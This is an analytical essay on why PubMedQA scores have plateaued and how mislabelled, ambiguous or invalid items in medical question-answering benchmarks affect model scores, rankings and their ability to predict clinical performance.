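PubMedQA scores have hardly changed in three years. The top score on PubMedQA's leaderboard has been 82.0% since November 2023, and the fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 scored between 74.8% and 81.6%. Exam scores rose a lot over the same period. The table shows the scores Nananukul and Kejriwal give for two older models and the best of their fourteen.

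| Benchmark | Codex (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Best of fourteen (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.2% | 86.1% | 94.7% |
| MedMCQA | 59.7% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| PubMedQA | 78.2% | 81.2% | 81.6% |

Differences in testing may explain part of this. The leaderboard has three GPT-4 entries from 2023, with scores of 75.2%, 80.4% and 82.0%, so the version and the instructions matter about as much as the choice among the fourteen newer models. The 82.0% entry used Medprompt, which shows the model similar questions with their answers and combines several attempts, while Nananukul and Kejriwal gave every model the same plain instructions. They did not test any Claude or Gemini model, and the leaderboard's latest entry dates from April 2024, so the strongest current models might score higher.

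But PubMedQA also fails to separate weak models from strong ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got one fewer question right than GPT-5.6 Luna, although it scored 27 points lower on MedQA. On average, the larger model from each company beat the smaller one by 8.8 points on MedQA and by 1.3 points on PubMedQA. *Medmarks* reports that letting OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer improved their scores on all but two tests, one of which was PubMedQA.

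If most of the remaining errors were failures of reasoning, stronger models and longer reasoning should reduce them, as they do on the exams. Errors that persist could instead come from wrong labels, "maybe" items on which competent readers differ, or a misunderstanding that all the models share.

### Questions that every model missed

Nananukul and Kejriwal counted how many of twelve models answered each question correctly.

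| Benchmark | Questions | All twelve right | All twelve wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 52% | 0.9% |
| MedBullets | 303 | 33% | 1.7% |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 40% | 4.8% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 57% | 8.4% |

PubMedQA has the largest share at both extremes. All twelve models missed 42 of its questions. One is whether the Barthel index, a score for how well someone manages everyday tasks such as dressing, is enough on its own to measure outcome after a stroke. The gold label is "yes", but they all answered "no". Another is whether counting follicles in the ovaries predicts the outcome of IVF better than a woman's age and hormone level. The label is "maybe", but they all answered "yes".

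The answer to the IVF question depends on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", a pattern that Nananukul and Kejriwal noticed in PubMedQA. A model that has never seen the dataset's criteria for "maybe" can only guess which label applies. In MedMCQA, by contrast, many of the missed questions have garbled answer options.

On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight models agreed on the same answer. This suggests that the answer key may be wrong, but the evidence is weaker for PubMedQA than for the exams because a PubMedQA question has only two wrong answers. If twelve models missed a question and chose between those two at random, eight or more would agree 39% of the time. With three wrong answers, as in the exams, the figure is 6%. At least 29 of the 42 missed PubMedQA questions (69%) must have had this much agreement, so chance is unlikely to be the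 whole explanation. However, models from different companies train on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistake.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys of 612 questions. They gave it each question, its options and the key, but not the other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection.

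| Questions | Number | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed | No lasting objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 42 |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 | 385 |
| All twelve models right (sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Only 19 of the 107 answer keys seemed plainly wrong or outdated. More often, the question had a second defensible answer or was unclear. For about two fifths of the 107, no objection to the key held up, so the models may really have been wrong.

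The audit's weakness is that the language model that carried it out may share the other models' mistakes. It found no fault in the 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, but it would probably miss a wrong key that all the models have learned to repeat. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the flagged questions as needing review by clinicians, not as confirmed errors.

Even if all of these 42 PubMedQA labels were wrong, they would explain less than half of the errors made by the best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus. It got 408 of the 500 questions right and 92 wrong. Excluding the 42 questions would raise its score to 89.1% (408 of 458), but it would still have 50 errors on questions that at least one other model answered correctly.

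Those 50 errors look systematic rather than random. If the models erred on different questions, a majority vote should correct most of the errors. The vote of all twelve scored 82.2%, only three questions better than Qwen 3.7 Plus alone, so the models evidently tend to get the same questions wrong. Giving them the written criteria for "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be an easy way to find out how much of this comes from not knowing them.

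### When doctors check the answer key

For *Medmarks*, a practising physician reviewed samples from four benchmarks. The published results list examples without sample sizes or error rates, so they show what kinds of fault exist but not how common they are.

- *MedQA (three examples).* All three lack something the reader needs: a photograph of a patient's nails, a heart tracing, and a summary of a study.
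- *MedMCQA (six examples).* One question about the angle of a dental blade has the options "A", "B", "C" and "D", with no text. Another offers four concentrations of an eye drug without units.
- *CareQA (two examples).* In this set of healthcare exam questions, the physician objected to the treatment options. For an abscess near the anus, the key is surgical drainage, but the physician would also give antibiotics.
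- *PubMedQA (four examples).* One reads "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?"

The PubMedQA examples are probably not from the expert-labelled set. Putting "Do" in front of "a critical analysis" is what the program that made the artificial set would do to a title, and researchers would be unlikely to write such a question themselves. If the examples are from the artificial set, they are a good reason to distrust that set but no evidence about the 1,000 expert-labelled items, which include the 500 test questions.

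The most careful check of MedQA comes from Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), for which at least three US doctors examined each test question. The doctors judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for evaluation: 3.8% lacked information such as a figure, 2.9% had a wrong label, and 0.7% were ambiguous.

The error rate is similar for MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark with medical sections. Gema, Leang and colleagues re-examined 5,700 of its questions by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. The rate varies widely by subject, and was 57% for the virology questions they analysed.

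The highest rate is for MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical quantity, such as a risk score or a due date. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit by five independent copies of an AI agent, which flagged 279 of the 1,047 test labels (26.6%) as likely errors. Some labels relied on values extracted incorrectly from the notes, and others were calculated with the wrong rule. For some questions, the audit's recommendation is to keep them but change the label to "N/A".

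A physician on the team reviewed seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the agents every time. This is encouraging, but with only seven cases, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 65%, which would make about 17% of the test labels wrong instead of 27%. The physician also chose the seven cases and read the agents' criticism before judging, which makes agreement more likely.

The labels in MedCalc-Bench can be wrong even though they come from published formulas rather than anyone's opinion. A calculation has several steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the result wrong. An expert can't tell that an answer of 3.7 should be 4.2 without redoing the calculation.

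### How wrong labels change scores and rankings

Let e be the share of items with wrong labels, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the share of wrong labels that the model happens to match. Its measured score is

score = (1 − e)a + em.

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e because it never matches a wrong label. With 6% of the labels wrong, it scores 94%, and any model that scores higher must match some of the wrong labels.

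MedQA may already have reached this point. If 7.4% (94) of its 1,273 test questions are unfit, 1,179 are sound. The two best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested each got 1,205 right, so each must have matched the key on at least 26 unfit questions, even if it answered every sound one correctly. Guessing among four options would achieve nearly that. But the models presumably missed some sound questions too, so the real number is probably higher. They may have inferred the answer from the rest of the text when a figure was missing, or memorised it.

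Wrong labels can also put the weaker of two models ahead. This happens when the stronger model's lead on the sound items is smaller than the weaker one's advantage on the wrong labels:

(1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) < e(m₂ − m₁),

where model 1 is the stronger one. Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong:

| | Accuracy on sound items | Wrong labels matched | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 96% | 10% | 90.8% |
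| Weaker model | 94% | 45% | 91.1% |

A weaker model could match more wrong labels than a stronger one because its developer trained it on questions from the same source, with the same mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. They found that increasing the share of wrong labels by a few percentage points would reverse the ranking of some models.

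Reversals are likely only when two models are close. In the example, the weaker model's 35-point advantage on the wrong labels makes up for a gap of about 2 points on the sound items, but it could not make up for a gap of 5. Labels that every model misses have no effect on the ranking, because they lower all the scores equally. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the 125 questions whose keys the audit had faulted, every model gained two or three points and the order stayed the same, except that a tie was broken.

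### Does the label reflect the results or the authors' opinion?

A PubMedQA label can match a paper's conclusion and still misrepresent its results, because researchers sometimes describe their findings more favourably than the data justify, a practice known as spin. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 trials whose main comparison showed no significant difference, and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts (*Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*). A typical method is to emphasise a secondary result or a subgroup that did show a benefit.

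Under PubMedQA's written criteria, a treatment with no significant benefit should be labelled "no". But annotator 1 read the study's conclusion, and if it stresses the one subgroup that improved, "maybe" or even "yes" is a natural choice. When annotators 1 and 2 discussed their disagreements, they mostly settled on annotator 1's label.

Medical training gives little protection against spin. In a later experiment, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, either as published or rewritten without the spin. Those who read the versions with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial, by about 0.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

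The 58% figure can't be applied directly to PubMedQA because it comes from trials with disappointing main results, where the temptation to use spin is greatest, and many PubMedQA items are not about trials. Authors who put a question in their title also report negative answers fairly often. Spin probably affects a minority of the labels, but nobody has measured how many.

Treating a correlation as a cause is a subtler kind of overstatement. In the statin study, the surgeons did not randomly assign patients to take statins, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect heart rhythm. The title asks whether statins *reduce* atrial fibrillation, which is a question about cause. A strict reader could reasonably answer "maybe", because a study of this kind can't settle it, and would be marked wrong.

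PubMedQA's builders were entitled to define "yes" as they did, and the label is correct by that definition. But a model that was better than the papers' authors at judging what their data show would lose marks on the papers that claim too much. To measure this effect, experts in research methods could label a sample of the items from the results alone, without seeing the conclusions, and compare their answers with the gold labels.

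### Errors and disagreements

Some disputed labels are mistakes that any expert would acknowledge once someone pointed them out, for example when a question refers to a photograph that isn't there. Other disputes continue after both sides have given their reasons. The physician who wanted antibiotics as well as drainage for the abscess has a case, but a surgeon could reply that the question asked for the main treatment, which is clearly drainage.

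Estimates of the error rate therefore depend on how many experts have to object. Saab, Tu and colleagues estimated 7.4% for MedQA when they required the doctors to be unanimous. When a majority was enough, they would discard up to a fifth of the questions. (The audits of Humanity's Last Exam differed for a similar reason.) The lower figure mostly covers clear mistakes, while the higher one also includes questions on which competent doctors differ, so neither is the true error rate.

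Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, show how little two experts may agree. They collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, and asked people to mark the sections that contained factual errors. Medical experts then reviewed the sections where the annotators had disagreed or where a language model had found a possible error. For 114 sections, two experts gave independent verdicts:

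| Verdicts | Sections |
|---|---|
| Both found an error | 90 |
| Neither found an error | 2 |
| They disagreed | 22 |

The two experts agreed on 92 of the 114 sections, or 81%, which sounds good. But they called so many sections wrong that they would often have agreed by accident. Of the 228 individual verdicts, 202 (89%) were "error". Two people who gave that verdict 89% of the time, without reading anything, would agree on about 80% of the sections. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

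α = (0.807 − 0.797) / (1 − 0.797) = 0.05,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts agreed that most of these sections had errors, but hardly at all on which ones were the exceptions.

This is an extreme case, since the sections were included because someone had already suspected a mistake. The same calculation gives a better result for PubMedQA. Its two annotators initially agreed on between 68.4% and 78.0% of the test items. If each used the three labels about as often as they occur in the final data, they would have agreed on 43% by chance. That puts their agreement beyond chance between 0.44 and 0.61, which most researchers would call moderate. The labels carry a good deal of information about the papers, but the annotators initially disagreed on many of them and then settled on an answer.

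Cecil and Freedman conclude that even an expert's ruling on a disputed item should count as one more view of the data, not as the final truth. They also found that the original labellers missed many errors that the experts later confirmed, so a single round of labelling is a poor basis for this kind of benchmark.

Benchmark builders could publish the disagreement instead of hiding it behind a single label. Suppose five doctors label each PubMedQA item, and three choose "yes" and two choose "maybe" for one of them. With a single label, a model that answers "maybe" gets nothing. If a model's credit is the share of doctors who gave the same answer, it gets 0.4 for "maybe" and 0.6 for "yes". The best possible score is then below 100%, and the builders can calculate it. If the doctors are unanimous on 80% of the items and split three to two on the rest, it is

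0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%.

A model that scored 90% on such a test would have almost no room left to improve, but readers can't tell from today's PubMedQA scores how much room a model has left. The test costs more because it needs several doctors for every item. It also can't correct a mistake that most of the doctors make, and it would give partial credit for careless answers as well as thoughtful ones.

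PubMedQA already allows a rough version of this. Its files contain both annotators' original answers, so a researcher could score a model separately on the items where the annotators initially agreed and on the 110 to 158 test items where they didn't. If current models are nearly perfect on the agreed items and do badly on the disputed ones, the plateau is mostly due to the labels. If the models also make many errors on the agreed items, they are the more likely cause.

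### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

A benchmark with flawless labels could still measure the wrong thing. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test benchmarks before using them to test models. Construct validity, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A depression questionnaire, for example, is only useful if its scores agree with other evidence, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Exams for doctors have been checked in this way for decades, but with human candidates. A student who can answer a question about a rare disease has usually learned a lot of other medicine too, and the same may not be true of a model.

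Alaa and colleagues tried the idea on MedQA, using records from a large academic hospital. For each question, they took the correct answer, usually a drug or a diagnosis, and searched for ten doctors' notes that included it in the plan for the patient. They then tested whether models that had answered the exam question could also make the decision in the real cases.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases, if right on MedQA |
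|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The values in the last column are at most 56%, but they should be close to 100% if a correct exam answer meant that a model could use the same knowledge on a patient. GPT-4's value is only one point above its accuracy on all the hospital cases. The models' rankings on MedQA and on the hospital cases are practically unrelated (a rank correlation of about −0.03), although seven models are too few to establish much. Llama 3, for example, was second from last on MedQA and first on the hospital cases.

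The questions also differ from the notes in content. MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and its case descriptions contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes. An exam writer includes what the candidate needs and leaves out the many irrelevant details found in a hospital record.

These figures probably exaggerate how bad MedQA is. The exam questions came with answer options and the hospital cases did not, so some of the drop is the usual effect of removing options. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and its 71% on MedQA is far below the 86.1% others have reported, so the set-up may not have suited the model. Two patients who take the same drug may also have little else in common, and Alaa and colleagues accept that matching cases by the answer alone may measure similarity poorly.

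Even perfect matching would leave another problem, because the "correct" decision for a hospital case is whatever the doctor wrote in the notes. That is also an expert label, from one busy person, and nobody checked it. A model that recommended a better drug than the doctor did would be marked wrong.

Alaa and colleagues offer the experiment as a proof of concept, and their larger proposal doesn't depend on these numbers. They want hospitals to test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Researchers could then rank benchmarks by how well they predict models' real performance.

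They also discuss three objections to relying on benchmarks. The first is that medicine changes, so a fixed test slowly goes out of date. The second is that only a study in a hospital can show whether a model improves doctors' decisions, which is what matters to patients. The third is that a model that talks to patients should perhaps be tested in simulated conversations. They reply that most researchers have no access to a hospital, and that a simulated conversation is also an artificial test that someone has to validate. This is a convincing defence of using benchmarks to compare models cheaply, but it doesn't justify letting a hospital skip its own trial.

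Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, gathered 702 evaluations of 85 models on clinical tasks from 168 published studies, and calculated how well each benchmark predicted the results. MedQA predicted them best, with a rank correlation of 0.59. PubMedQA had a correlation of 0.39, the second lowest of 15 benchmarks and lower than the 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

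"Clinical" is a loose label for those evaluations, since 66% were multiple-choice tests and many used exam questions or quizzes. MedQA's lead may therefore partly reflect a shared format. MedQA scores predicted results well for diagnosis and treatment, but much less well for talking to patients or extracting information from records. About 42% of the scores on medical benchmarks were missing, so Kim and Yoon had to estimate them from the others.

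Two things other than faulty labels could explain PubMedQA's poor result. Its scores are so close together that chance decides much of the ranking, which makes the ranking a poor predictor of anything else. PubMedQA was also built to test whether a model can work out what a study found, rather than whether it can look after patients. A fairer check would compare PubMedQA scores with how accurately the same models interpret complete papers, as judged by professional evidence reviewers. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored one question apart on PubMedQA, would be a good pair to start with.
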